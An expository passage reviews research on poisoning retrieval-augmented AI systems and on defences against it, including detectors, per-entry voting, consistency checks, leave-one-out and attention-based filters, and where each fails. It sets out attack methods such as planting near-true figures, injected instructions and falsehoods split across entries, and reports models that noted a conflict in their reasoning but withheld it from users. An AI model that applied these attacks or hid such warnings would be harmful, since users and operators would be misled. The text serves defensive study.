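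Traces in a text show how it was produced, which is only loosely connected to whether it is true. The 14-day page has the policy team's style because the policy team wrote it. An adversary who changes 30 to 45 on a genuine page leaves every other word unchanged.

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, a study from Tampere University in Finland, measured how much detection depends on such traces. Their detector looks for phrases that override instructions, strange formatting, contradictions within an entry or between entries, and entries whose meaning is far from the rest. These signals produce a poison score P. The system also measures how well the retrieved entries agree with each other (C). After the model has answered, a second program measures how strongly the entries support the answer (F). The system combines the three:

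T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

It distrusts the answer if T is below 0.5, and it lowers T further when P is above 0.7.

The researchers used entries from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. They asked 50 questions with the entries unaltered, then the same 50 after altering 30% of them. They later repeated the test with 40 rules for writing secure software. The table shows recall for each kind of alteration.

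| Alteration | Recall on TruthfulQA | 95% interval | Recall on secure-coding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending an instruction | 100% | 80–100% | 100% |
| Appending a contradiction | 53% | 30–75% | 0% |
| Adding false qualifiers | 20% | 7–45% | 0% |
| Swapping a name or number | 0% | 0–20% | 58% |

The support score F explains part of the failure on swaps. If the agent reads the 45-day page and answers "45 days", F is high because the page fully supports the answer. F alone caught none of the altered entries in the main test, which mixed all four alterations. Entries with a swapped name or number had an average P of about 0.32. At that P, if F and C were both 0.9, T would be about 0.85 and the system would trust the answer.

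Each TruthfulQA run had only about 15 altered samples, so the intervals are wide. The study also counts an altered entry as missed when the retriever never returned it, so its recall figures are slightly too low. The secure-coding results are a stronger reason to doubt that the TruthfulQA ranking generalises. There, the detector caught 7 of 12 swaps, because a changed identifier or value clashed with the other rules, but it caught no contradictions. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged 17 of the 68 clean samples.

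Giri and colleagues call the failure on swapped facts an architectural limit that neither a different threshold nor deeper retrieval would remove. Results from one detector with hand-written rules cannot establish that alone, but the argument from identical texts is an independent reason to expect it. The secure-coding result is consistent with that argument, because comparing one rule with the others uses evidence from outside the entry.

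### Small errors and the model's own knowledge

A language model's training gives it some outside evidence at no extra cost. Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence is worth. If a page states the value x, then

odds that the page is right = [P(x | right) / P(x | wrong)] × odds before reading x

P(x | right) is the probability that the model would have given x from its own knowledge, and P(x | wrong) is the share of wrong pages that state x.

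Suppose 95% of pages are right, so the odds that a page is right are 19 to 1 before the model reads it. One page gives a drug's maximum daily dose, which the model knows only roughly. For simplicity, assume that each of the three doses below appears on 10% of wrong pages.

| Dose on the page | Model's probability that this is the real maximum | Odds after reading | Chance that the page is right |
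|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 30% | 57 to 1 | 98% |
| 45 mg | 10% | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 300 mg | 0.01% | 0.019 to 1 | 2% |

If the true maximum is 30 mg, the tenfold error stands out, but the 45 mg page is almost as believable as the correct one. A threshold strict enough to reject 45 mg would also reject many correct pages. An adversary who understands this will choose a value close to the truth. Even if such adversaries raised the share of wrong pages giving 45 mg to 30%, the page would still have an 86% chance of being right.

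A model can detect a small error when it has firm information about the subject. If it gave 45 mg only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct before reading the page, the page's chance of being right would fall to 16%. The model has no such information about the retailer's refund period. It has only the general information that shops commonly give 14, 30, 45 or 60 days, so it has little reason to doubt any of these figures and would flag only something like 4,500.

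Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether models adopt wrong answers from documents they are given. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They replaced the answer with wrong ones, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and turning names into similar, fictitious or comical ones. On questions the model had answered correctly without the document, OpenAI's GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 61% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 31%. Both models did so less often as the error grew.

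In one example, the question was the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a false figure of 45 mg but rejected 300 mg. On its own it had answered 20 mg, so the plausible error didn't replace a correct answer. It also rejected 12 mg, which is closer to 20 mg than 45 mg is, so distance from the model's own answer doesn't fully explain which doses it accepted.

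The examples also contain a false figure that the researchers didn't plant. They list the Olympic record for men's 10,000-metre speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of more than 700 km/h. The best skaters take over 12 minutes. GPT-4o gave the same impossible time without being given any document.

Wu and colleagues found that the more confident a model is in its own answer, the less likely it is to follow a retrieved document, as Bayes' rule predicts. They used this to build a simple correction, which compares the model's confidence with and without the document and keeps the answer with the relatively higher confidence. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also raised the rate at which the model rejected correct documents in favour of its own wrong answers from 2.1% to 8.5%.

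### Newer tests of the same conflict

The models in *ClashEval* are long out of date, but five studies from 2026 test the same conflict with other models or questions. *ClashEval*'s headline rate holds up in one small study, *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026), which gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B three passages for questions that they could answer unaided. When all three passages were false, GPT-4o lost the right answer in 57% of cases and Llama in 56%. For example, the number of neurons in the brain became 97 billion. But GPT-4o also lost 38% of its right answers, and Llama 42%, when the passages came from Wikipedia and were supposed to be correct. The false content therefore accounts for perhaps 15 to 19 points of the loss, and the test covered only 74 questions for GPT-4o and about 50 for Llama.

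*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) supports the prediction about firm knowledge. Llama followed a conflicting passage on 57% of the questions it had answered correctly by itself, compared with 83% of those it had got wrong.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) separated the two situations by date. They wrote a false passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events, some before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their training data end) and some after. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and told it to give the answer it believed. A second, called Verify, told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to use it as the primary basis for the answer. The table gives the percentage of false answers that four of the models adopted.

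| Model | Before cutoff, plain prompt | Before cutoff, Verify | After cutoff, plain prompt | After cutoff, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 | 94.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |

GPT-5.1 resisted more than half of the false passages about events it could have learned of in training, but almost none about later events. A company's refund rule poses the same problem for every model, however recent, because the rule probably never appeared in the training data.

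On events before the cutoff, the Verify prompt made things worse because it told the model to treat the passage as primary as well as to check it. A false passage can be coherent and relevant, so it passes the check. Verify also made GPT-5.1 reject many true passages, and its accuracy on questions with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%. A third prompt warned that the passage might mislead and told the model to prefer its own knowledge. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 returned to the right answer on 546 of the 552 questions where Verify had replaced a right answer with a false one, and its accuracy with true passages hardly changed. On events after the cutoff, however, o4-mini still adopted 75% of false answers with this prompt. An operator can reasonably use such a prompt for general facts, but not for company policy, because the model has no knowledge of its own about it.

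Lai and Huang used single passages with no stated source, and the same model wrote the passages and judged the answers. Their results provide little evidence about an agent that can see several entries or look up an author.

The most recent study, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), covers stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers selected 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models reliably answered correctly. For each question, a model wrote a document defending a wrong answer in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia article or a scientific article. The researchers then put the document into a realistic request, such as drafting a leaflet, and recorded whether the tested model told the user about the conflict.

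The models almost always objected to the least plausible documents but objected to the most plausible only about a quarter of the time, and all five showed this decline. The models rated plausibility, so a human expert might order the documents differently. Luo and colleagues gave the models no system prompt, and a well-written one might lead them to object more often.

In a simpler multiple-choice version of the test, Google's Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their answers to users. An operator who logs the agent's reasoning might therefore find warnings that users never received. The models also sometimes mentioned the conflict and still gave the false answer.

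A model can hold the right fact and not use it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) presented the same falsehoods in five framings to Minerva-7B. The model made 18 errors when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, compared with one to four in each of the other framings. In 25 of its 29 errors, the researchers could read the right answer in the model's internal layers. The study tested only this one small model, but the framing that caused most errors resembles an agent's ordinary work. An agent processing a refund reads "45 days" as a premise of its task, without being asked whether the figure is true.

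### A disagreement does not show which side is wrong

When the page and the model disagree, a system might simply trust whichever is more reliable in general, or react more strongly the more they disagree. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use Bayes' rule to show why neither policy is enough. For a conflict in which at most one side is right,

odds that the page is right and not the model = [how often pages win such conflicts / how often the model wins] × [P(evidence | page right) / P(evidence | model right)]

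The page and the model can disagree by the same amount whichever of them is wrong. If a disagreement of that size is equally likely in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the disagreement doesn't change the odds that the page is wrong rather than the model.

Pham Van and Tran checked this with AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model's answer towards the retrieved text more strongly when the two disagree more. When the retrieved text was wrong, the average strength of the push was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. On the questions the model knew, it answered wrongly 70% of the time with AdaCAD and 20% without it. AdaCAD was the best method tested when the retrieved text was correct.

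Their own system separately collects what the model knows. It first has the model write down relevant facts six times, and it gives more weight to facts that recur. The operator also sets the share of pages expected to be right. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the system once on ClashEval, scoring it by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the plain model by 11 points. A method that ignored the documents did better still, by about 20 points, because 89% of the documents in the test were wrong. Few companies have a knowledge base that bad, so rankings on ClashEval are a poor guide to choosing a method.

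On housing law questions, which the model got wrong 60% of the time on its own, the system scored 2.0 with a Qwen model and the plain reader scored 11.4. The same is likely to happen with refund rules, where the model's notes could contain only guesses.

### People judging Wikipedia hoaxes

People also find it hard to tell whether a text is false just by reading it. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 Wikipedia articles that editors had deleted as hoaxes, such as one about a nonexistent language supposedly spoken on an island in California. They showed people pairs of articles, one hoax and one genuine, and asked which was the hoax, without letting them search the web or follow links. The participants chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a trained classifier on the same pairs.

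The classifier's advantage came largely from information outside the article. Real subjects usually appear in other Wikipedia articles before anyone writes a page about them, while invented ones rarely do. Many hoaxes also came from accounts created for the purpose. The participants tended to trust articles that looked well formatted. Wikipedia's editors seem to have had a similar bias, because the genuine articles they wrongly flagged looked even less like typical Wikipedia pages than the hoaxes did.

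Of the hoaxes discovered on Wikipedia, volunteers who check new articles flagged 90% within an hour of the first check. About one in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One article about an invented war held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years. These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has found, so the true survival times are longer.

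Kumar and colleagues studied only articles whose whole subject was invented. They left out false facts inside otherwise sound articles because Wikipedia has no way to mark one sentence as false, which made such cases too hard to collect. An altered refund period, which is a false fact of this kind, would probably be harder to spot than a hoax article, because the subject is real, other pages mention it, and a trusted colleague may have written everything but the number.

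### True entries that mislead

Accurate entries can still mislead an agent if they are one-sided. Suppose the retailer's agent helps customers choose between two coffee machines, and the maker of one plants twenty accurate pages about the other's faults. Every page would pass a fact-check, but the agent's advice would probably favour the maker's own machine.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured this effect, which they call stance poisoning, on 210 questions about public controversies. They planted source-based documents that argued for only one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and found all 252 factually supported. Another model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, and the researchers averaged the scores.

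When planted documents made up an average of 6.4% of the debate material on each topic, the average shift was +0.115 for documents in favour and −0.129 for documents against. At 18.9%, it was +0.373 and −0.325. Four models from other companies also shifted in the direction of the planted documents. The percentages are shares of the material on each topic, not of the whole knowledge base of more than 50,000 documents, so an adversary needs only a few entries per topic.

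The defence changes which entries the model receives. A small classifier labels the top 20 retrieved entries as for, against or neutral. The software then picks the two highest-ranked entries on each side and one neutral entry, and looks further down the ranking if a category has too few. An added instruction tells the model to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides. The table gives the average score at the 18.9% level.

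| Defence | Documents planted in favour | Documents planted against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Instruction only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced selection only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Both | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The instruction does little on its own because it cannot supply arguments that the retriever left out. Choosing entries for varied content doesn't necessarily balance the sides either, since five varied entries can all argue for the same side. A standard method of selecting for variety let through slightly fewer planted documents than balanced selection, but it left a stronger bias (−0.148) when those documents argued the "against" side.

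The classifier needs no extra call to a large model and adds about 1.5% to the answering time on a graphics processor. When nothing had been planted in the knowledge base, a judge model scored the defended answers higher than the undefended ones for coverage of the arguments (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0) and almost the same for accuracy.

The classifier mislabelled at least one of the five chosen entries for 23% to 31% of the questions, though the full defence still left little bias in those cases. More seriously, all 210 questions were open controversies. On a settled question, such as whether a recalled heater is safe to use, reserving two of five places for each side would give a baseless view as much room as a well-supported one. The operator must therefore decide which questions count as contested. Balanced selection also takes the highest-ranked entries on each side without judging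 their quality. An adversary who knows the rule could plant weak arguments for the side it opposes, but Yang and colleagues did not test this tactic.

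## Checking retrieved entries against one another

The rest of the retrieved set is the easiest outside evidence to get about an entry, because the system already has it. If nine pages give a 30-day refund period and one gives 45 days, the 45-day page is probably wrong, even though nothing in its own text suggests an error. The nine pages support one another as long as none of them copied the figure from another. Some defences have the model answer from each entry separately and then combine the answers. Others let the model read all the entries together, then measure how much each one influences the answer and drop any whose influence looks excessive.

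### Answering from one entry at a time

When a model reads all the entries in one prompt, a planted entry can change how it treats the others, for instance by declaring them obsolete. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) prevented this with a system called RobustRAG, which uses an approach they call isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question once for each entry, seeing only that entry each time. If the entry doesn't contain the answer, the model replies "I don't know", which counts as an abstention. Software then combines the answers.

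The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose the retriever returns ten clean entries about refunds, and eight lead to the answer "30 days" while two lead to abstentions. An adversary then plants entries that give 45 days. The retriever still returns ten entries, so each planted entry replaces a clean one, in the worst case one that supports 30 days. In that case, 30 days still wins 5 to 3 against three planted entries, but a fourth ties the vote at 4 to 4.

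In general, let n1 be the number of clean votes for the leading answer, n2 the number for the runner-up, and k' the number of planted entries. The adversary does the most damage by removing k' votes from the leader and adding k' to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

n1 − k' > n2 + k', which means k' < (n1 − n2) / 2

With 8 votes to 0, the vote withstands up to three planted entries.

Xiang and colleagues use a slightly less strict condition, because an adversary who can only add entries pushes out the lowest-ranked ones. For k' planted entries, they drop the bottom k' clean entries and require the leading answer's margin among the rest to exceed k'. If the two abstaining entries ranked last, four planted entries would push out them and only two supporters, and 30 days would win by 6 to 4. The worst-case formula applies to an adversary with a stolen staff account, who can choose which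 of the 30-day pages to change.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the planted text. An injected instruction can corrupt only the answer drawn from its own entry, even if the adversary knows exactly how the defence works. A detector offers weaker protection because an adversary can reword a text until it passes, whereas rewording an entry can't give it more than one vote.

### Combining answers that are not multiple choice

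Counting votes is easy when the possible answers are fixed but harder when they are free text, because "30 days" and "customers have thirty days" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two methods for combining free-text answers.

The first counts keywords. Software extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer, such as names and numbers, and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(αn, β) answers, where n is the number of answers that were not abstentions. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords alone.

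With Xiang and colleagues' settings for short answers (α = 0.2 and β = 3), a keyword needs to appear in only two of eight answers, because 0.2 × 8 is 1.6. So in the refund vote that 30 days won by 5 to 3, the phrase "45 days" would also pass the filter, and the model would receive both figures without the counts. These settings suit the case of one planted entry, which most of the experiments covered. Stricter settings withstand more planted entries but also discard more true keywords.

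The second method works while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG gets these probabilities separately for each entry, adds them up, and chooses the token with the highest total. If its lead over the runner-up is too small, RobustRAG can use the token the model would have chosen with no entries. A probability can't exceed 1, so k' planted entries can add at most k' to any token's total. This method keeps more detail in long answers, but the operator needs access to the model's probabilities.

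The researchers tested RobustRAG on the top ten results from Google Search, with 100 questions from each of three question sets. For each question, they worked out every answer the system could give if an adversary controlled one of the ten results, and counted the question as guaranteed only if all of those answers were right. With Mistral-7B, 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news were guaranteed, and the system answered 81% correctly without an attack. For short free-text answers, the keyword method guaranteed 38% of the news questions and 26% of those from Natural Questions, and it answered 71% and 61% correctly without an attack. The guaranteed shares fell to 59%, 28% and 20%, respectively, if the adversary could alter an existing result instead of adding one.

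These figures are lower bounds, and actual attacks did much less damage than the bounds allow. On the news questions, injected instructions succeeded against Llama 2 97% of the time with ordinary RAG, 12% with the keyword method and 5% with the probability method. RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, despite making ten separate calls, because each call reads only one entry.

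A refund period resembles the multiple-choice case more than the free-text one. The software can extract a number of days from each entry and count how many entries give each number, so the 71% guarantee is a better guide than the 26% one. A twelve-step runbook has no short answer to count.

The model also can't answer some questions when it reads each entry in isolation. If one page gives the refund period for sale items and another lists which items were on sale, neither page alone tells a customer the refund period for a particular item. As a partial remedy, Xiang and colleagues suggest giving the model three adjacent entries at a time, which eliminated a 7-point loss of accuracy in one of their tests. But ten entries then make only four groups, and two groups with bad entries are enough for a tie.

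### Keeping the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG*, a 2025 successor by Shen, Imana and colleagues, keeps the separate answers but uses them only to choose entries:

1. The model answers the question from each entry alone, and the software drops entries that lead to "I don't know".
2. A classifier that judges whether two statements contradict each other compares every pair of answers.
3. The software finds the largest group of entries in which no two answers contradict each other. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked entries.
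4. The model answers the question again from the full text of the entries in that group.

If five entries give 30, 45, 30, 14 and 30 days, the first, third and fifth form the largest group without a contradiction. Checking all groups takes milliseconds for up to 20 entries. For longer lists, the software draws small random samples of entries, favouring high-ranked ones, and compares the answers from the samples.

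The last step preserves detail that RobustRAG's keywords lose. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved entries. In the attacked runs, one of the ten contained an injected instruction. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, and the last three show a judge model's scores out of 100 for short biographies.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, bad entry ranked 1st | Questions, bad entry ranked 10th | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, bad entry ranked 1st | Biographies, bad entry ranked 10th |
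|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The method's guarantee is weaker than its accuracy suggests. With a perfect contradiction classifier, the method keeps all the good entries and removes all the planted ones as long as fewer than half are planted. With an imperfect classifier, the proof covers only sets in which up to a fifth of the entries are planted, and it holds with high probability only when the set is large. It also requires low error rates. With eight good entries, the classifier may wrongly find a contradiction in at most about 6% of agreeing pairs. The classifier that Shen and colleagues used is right on about 91% of ordinary test pairs and 70% of deliberately difficult ones. The remaining errors include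 other kinds of mistake, so its rate of false contradictions may be within the limit, but these figures suggest little margin at best.

The two teams disagree about whether a high rank is evidence that a page is reliable. Xiang and colleagues do not use ranks or dates because an adversary can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues argue that engineers have spent two decades making search engines resist such manipulation, so a false page is more likely to appear near the bottom. In their tests, the adversary controlled up to 40% of 50 results, always those ranked lowest, and their method lost accuracy much more slowly than RobustRAG. Assuming that false pages rank low is reasonable for Google's results, but a company's retriever usually ranks entries by similarity to the question, and an adversary can word a planted entry to match the question closely.

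### Clustering the entries without answering

Some defences look for a majority among the entries' vectors instead of generating ten separate answers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns every combination of n entries from the K retrieved into a vector. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these vectors, keeps the combination at its centre, and passes the model a weighted average of that combination's entries.

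The method needs most combinations to contain only clean entries. Ten entries make 45 pairs. If two entries are planted, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 are, which is less than half. On MS MARCO, with a fifth of the retrieved entries planted, Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate.

The proof limits how far planted entries can move the resulting vector, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A 30-day refund page and an otherwise identical 45-day page have almost the same vector, so the software could replace one with the other and remain well within the limit. Clustering works better against planted entries that differ from the others in more than one figure.

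### Leaving each entry out in turn

A planted entry has to change the answer to be of use to an adversary, and a defence can look for that change. RAGuard, which Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe, first has the model answer from all the retrieved entries. It then has the model answer again with one entry missing, once for each entry, and scores every entry as

A = (1 − s) + λ[ΔH]₊

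Here s is the similarity between the vectors of the model's answers with and without the entry. ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the entry is left out, estimated from the token probabilities of its answer. The brackets with the plus sign turn a negative value into zero, so an entry gets no score for making the model more certain. The weight λ is 0.5. RAGuard removes the entry with the highest score and has the model answer again.

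Suppose the retriever returns the 30-day policy page, a planted 45-day page and three pages about delivery, and the model answers "45 days". The figures for s and ΔH here are invented:

| Entry left out | New answer | s | ΔH | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted 45-day page | 30 days | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| 30-day policy page | 45 days | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Any delivery page | 45 days | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

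RAGuard removes the planted page, and the final answer is 30 days. It needs no examples of planted entries and no list of correct answers.

In the experiments on Natural Questions, the researchers had a language model rewrite correct passages to contain false facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. No attack succeeded with the leave-one-out filter on, but only 3% to 10% succeeded without it. The researchers ran the filter at only two attack levels, with planted passages for 10% and 30% of the questions. At those levels, 69 and 190 questions had a planted passage among the candidates. The attack rates for an ordinary retriever imply about 7 and 10 successes, so the filter prevented few wrong answers. Zero successes in 69 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of about 4%.

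The test provides even less evidence about how often the filter removes good entries, because the correct passage was among the five retrieved for only about a quarter to a third of the questions. When the filter was combined with a retriever that the team had trained to rank altered passages lower, the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five fell from 31.8% to 27.4% at the higher attack level.

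With five entries, the filter needs six generations per question instead of one. An operator who runs the model locally can process the five shortened versions together, which cuts the wait to about the time of two generations, but a company that pays per call would pay for all six.

Kumar and colleagues did not test the PoisonedRAG attack or attacks that shift opinions, inject instructions, flood the search results with irrelevant pages, or use access to the retriever's internals. They also expect the filter to fail when two planted entries agree. If two pages give 45 days and one is left out, the other still produces "45 days", so neither page gets a high score. Removing entries one after another might expose such a pair, but they haven't measured that. Small falsehoods are also hard to detect, because answers that differ by one year in a date have very similar vectors. In the refund example,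 s might easily be 0.95 instead of 0.8, and most of the score would then depend on the uncertainty term.

### Measuring influence through attention

Choudhary and colleagues look for influence inside the model, during a single generation. They begin by defining what it would mean for an attack to be stealthy, using a game of the kind that cryptographers use to define a secure cipher. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves a set of entries from the clean knowledge base. The adversary writes planted entries, up to a fixed share of the set, and the arbiter builds a second set that includes them. The defender receives both sets in random order and has to pick the corrupted one. The defender's advantage is

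advantage = |P(defender wins) − 1/2|

A defender who guesses by coin toss has an advantage of 0. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power has an advantage above τ, and perfectly stealthy if τ is 0.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that an adversary with only a few planted entries can't easily be stealthy, because those entries must outweigh many good ones. They estimate influence from the model's attention weights, which are numbers that the model computes to decide how much each token of its answer draws on each token of the prompt. For each entry, they add up the attention from the answer to the entry's most-attended tokens, then divide by the total for all entries. The result is the entry's share of the attention:

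share of entry t = score(t) / sum of the scores of all k entries

When many entries support an answer, their shares of the attention are roughly equal. When one planted entry produces the answer, its share is large and the variance of the shares rises. The filter removes the entry with the largest share, recalculates, and repeats until the variance falls below a threshold or it has removed as many entries as the operator expects an adversary to control. The threshold in the experiments was 26.2, with shares in percent. If nine of ten entries have equal shares and the tenth has a larger one, that threshold corresponds to a share of about 25% for the tenth. The filter would remove that entry if it had 28% of the attention but keep it at 24%.

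When Choudhary and colleagues played the game against successful attacks, the set with the higher variance was the corrupted one 78% of the time, an advantage of 0.28 over random guessing. The game is easier than real use because a live system receives only one set and has no clean version to compare it with.

The filter's effect on answers varied greatly by model. When one of ten entries contained an injected instruction, Mistral-7B answered 77% of multiple-choice questions correctly with the filter, 57% with RobustRAG's keyword method and 60% with no defence. The researchers report that the filter gains up to about 20 points under attack, which matches its lead over the keyword method here. With Llama 2 on the same test, the filter beat RobustRAG's probability method by more than 30 points. When the planted entry contained a false account instead, GPT-4o answered 50% to 55% of the same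 questions correctly with the filter and 63% with RobustRAG. The researchers couldn't read GPT-4o's attention weights, so they used Mistral's instead. With a small DeepSeek reasoning model on Natural Questions, injected instructions still succeeded 19% to 29% of the time with the filter, against 33% with no defence and 2% with RobustRAG. Running the filter before RobustRAG's keyword method beat the keyword method alone in all 18 combinations the team tried.

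Attention is only a rough sign of influence, and an adversary who knows about the filter can try to spread attention more evenly. Choudhary and colleagues wrote planted entries to do this and reached a success rate of up to 35%. They tested only 20 questions per dataset, gave the adversary the model's internals and the exact text of the good entries, and used up to 10,000 seconds of computing on each question. That much computing makes the attack impractical against many questions at once, but an adversary who wants to change one refund rule needs to do it only once.

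A false claim can also escape detection if it is divided among several entries, so that no single entry contains it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InceptionRAG* that such attacks succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions against the attention filter, compared with 88% with no defence. ReliabilityRAG did better but still let through 57%, probably because its last step puts the surviving entries back into one prompt. Voting on separate answers consistently reduced the attack's success, but markedly lowered accuracy on questions that need facts from several pages. An operator therefore has to choose between combining entries, which lets divided falsehoods through, and keeping them apart, which loses legitimate reasoning across pages.

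Another group of filters uses signals from the reranker, a smaller model that many systems use to reorder the retrieved entries by reading each one alongside the question. Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, trained a detector on the reranker's internal activations. It recognised more than 85% of corrupted sets and located more than 88% of the planted passages with very few false alarms, then replaced the suspect passages with others. Attack success fell by 89% on average across three question sets. Such a detector depends on the attack it was trained on, so its results under one attack are weak evidence of how well it would work against others. For systems that store facts as a network of linked entities, Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack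 on GraphRAG*, split a question into steps, check each step for inconsistencies, and remove the links that cause them.

### When only one page holds the answer

Choudhary and colleagues state the conditions their filter needs, and most of the methods above need similar ones. Planted entries must be a minority of the retrieved set. The good entries must agree with one another, and at least two of them must contain the right answer. The adversary must also be trying to get the agent to give a particular answer.

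Public question sets paired with Google Search or Wikipedia often meet these conditions, because many web pages give the same fact. Companies usually try to avoid such repetition in their own knowledge bases. A well-kept wiki has one page on refunds, so the other nine entries the retriever returns for a refund question are about delivery, exchanges or gift cards.

A vote on such a knowledge base does no harm while nobody is attacking. The nine irrelevant entries abstain, and 30 days wins by 1 to 0. But with n1 = 1 and n2 = 0, the condition is k' < 1/2, so the vote can't withstand even one planted entry. One planted page that gives 45 days would tie the vote, and ReliabilityRAG would settle the tie in favour of whichever page ranked higher. Two such pages would win outright.

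The methods that measure influence can do harm even without an attack. The refund page is the sole basis for the answer, so it gets most of the attention and the filter removes it. RAGuard's score also singles out the refund page, because leaving it out changes the answer from "30 days" to "I don't know". If the similarity s is 0.2 and the uncertainty rises, A is 0.8, while the delivery pages score 0. Choudhary and colleagues warn that their filter may remove good entries when few contain the answer, and Kumar and colleagues warn that their method may flag a harmless page with a unique fact. Choudhary and colleagues deliberately set their threshold low enough to flag some clean sets because losing one good entry rarely matters when others repeat its content, but it always matters on a wiki with only one refund page.

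With one planted page, these defenses can remove the correct page instead. Suppose that in the RAGuard example the model correctly answers "30 days" despite the planted page. Removing the policy page now changes the answer, so that page scores 0.4 and the planted page 0.1. RAGuard removes the policy page, and the model answers "45 days" from what is left. The attention filter also removes the policy page, because the model drew its correct answer from it.

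When the model retrieves one good page and one planted page, both filters therefore tend to reverse the answer it would have given without them. A model that followed the planted page 30% of the time without a filter could follow it as much as 70% of the time with one. The filter does more damage when the model is better at resisting false entries by itself. An operator could avoid most of this damage by letting a filter remove an entry only when at least two of the remaining entries support another answer, but the filter would then remove almost nothing from a knowledge base with one page per fact.

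Correct entries can also contradict one another. If the retailer allows 30 days for online orders and 14 for purchases in a shop, two correct pages give different answers to "How long do I have to return this?" A vote or a consistency check would discard one of them. The agent can remove the contradiction by asking the customer where they bought the item and adding the answer to the question. One-sided entries that are all true pass these checks because they don't contradict one another.

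### Adding copies, and the trouble with copies

If the correct answer appears in only one entry, a company could repeat it in others. A retailer, for example, could state its refund period in the FAQ, the email templates and the training manual as well as on the policy page. In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, planted entries succeeded much less often when more correct texts competed with them.

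Every copy of a rule needs updating when the rule changes. Suppose the retailer moves from 14 days to 30 and the policy team edits only its own page. The vote is now 3 to 1 for 14 days, with no adversary involved. An ordinary model that read all four entries together might notice that the policy page is newer, or that it contains the sentence "This replaces all earlier refund rules." In a vote, that sentence affects only the answer drawn from its own page. Because each entry is read in isolation, an attacker can't use a planted page to declare the others obsolete, but the policy team can't use its page to do so either.

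Copies of an entry also inflate a vote when someone other than the entry's writer makes them. Suppose a customer writes in a support ticket that refunds take 45 days. An agent condenses the ticket into a wiki page, a colleague pastes the page into a guide, and the guide turns up in two later tickets. The retriever returns all five entries, along with two pages that the policy team and the legal department wrote independently. Both of those pages give 30 days, so 45 days wins the vote 5 to 2.

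That count is misleading. Suppose the period is either 30 or 45 days, both equally likely at first, and each independent source is right 90% of the time. Each source then multiplies the odds in favour of its figure by 9. Treating all seven entries as independent gives odds of 9³, or 729 to 1, for 45 days. But the five entries that give 45 days all repeat one source's claim, so there is only one source for 45 days against two for 30, and the odds are 9 to 1 for 30 days.

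Software can merge entries whose wording is nearly identical, but rewritten copies are much harder to recognise, and agents rewrite text constantly. Counting sources instead of entries requires a record of where each entry's claim came from, which the entry's text usually doesn't contain.

### Why a false majority wins

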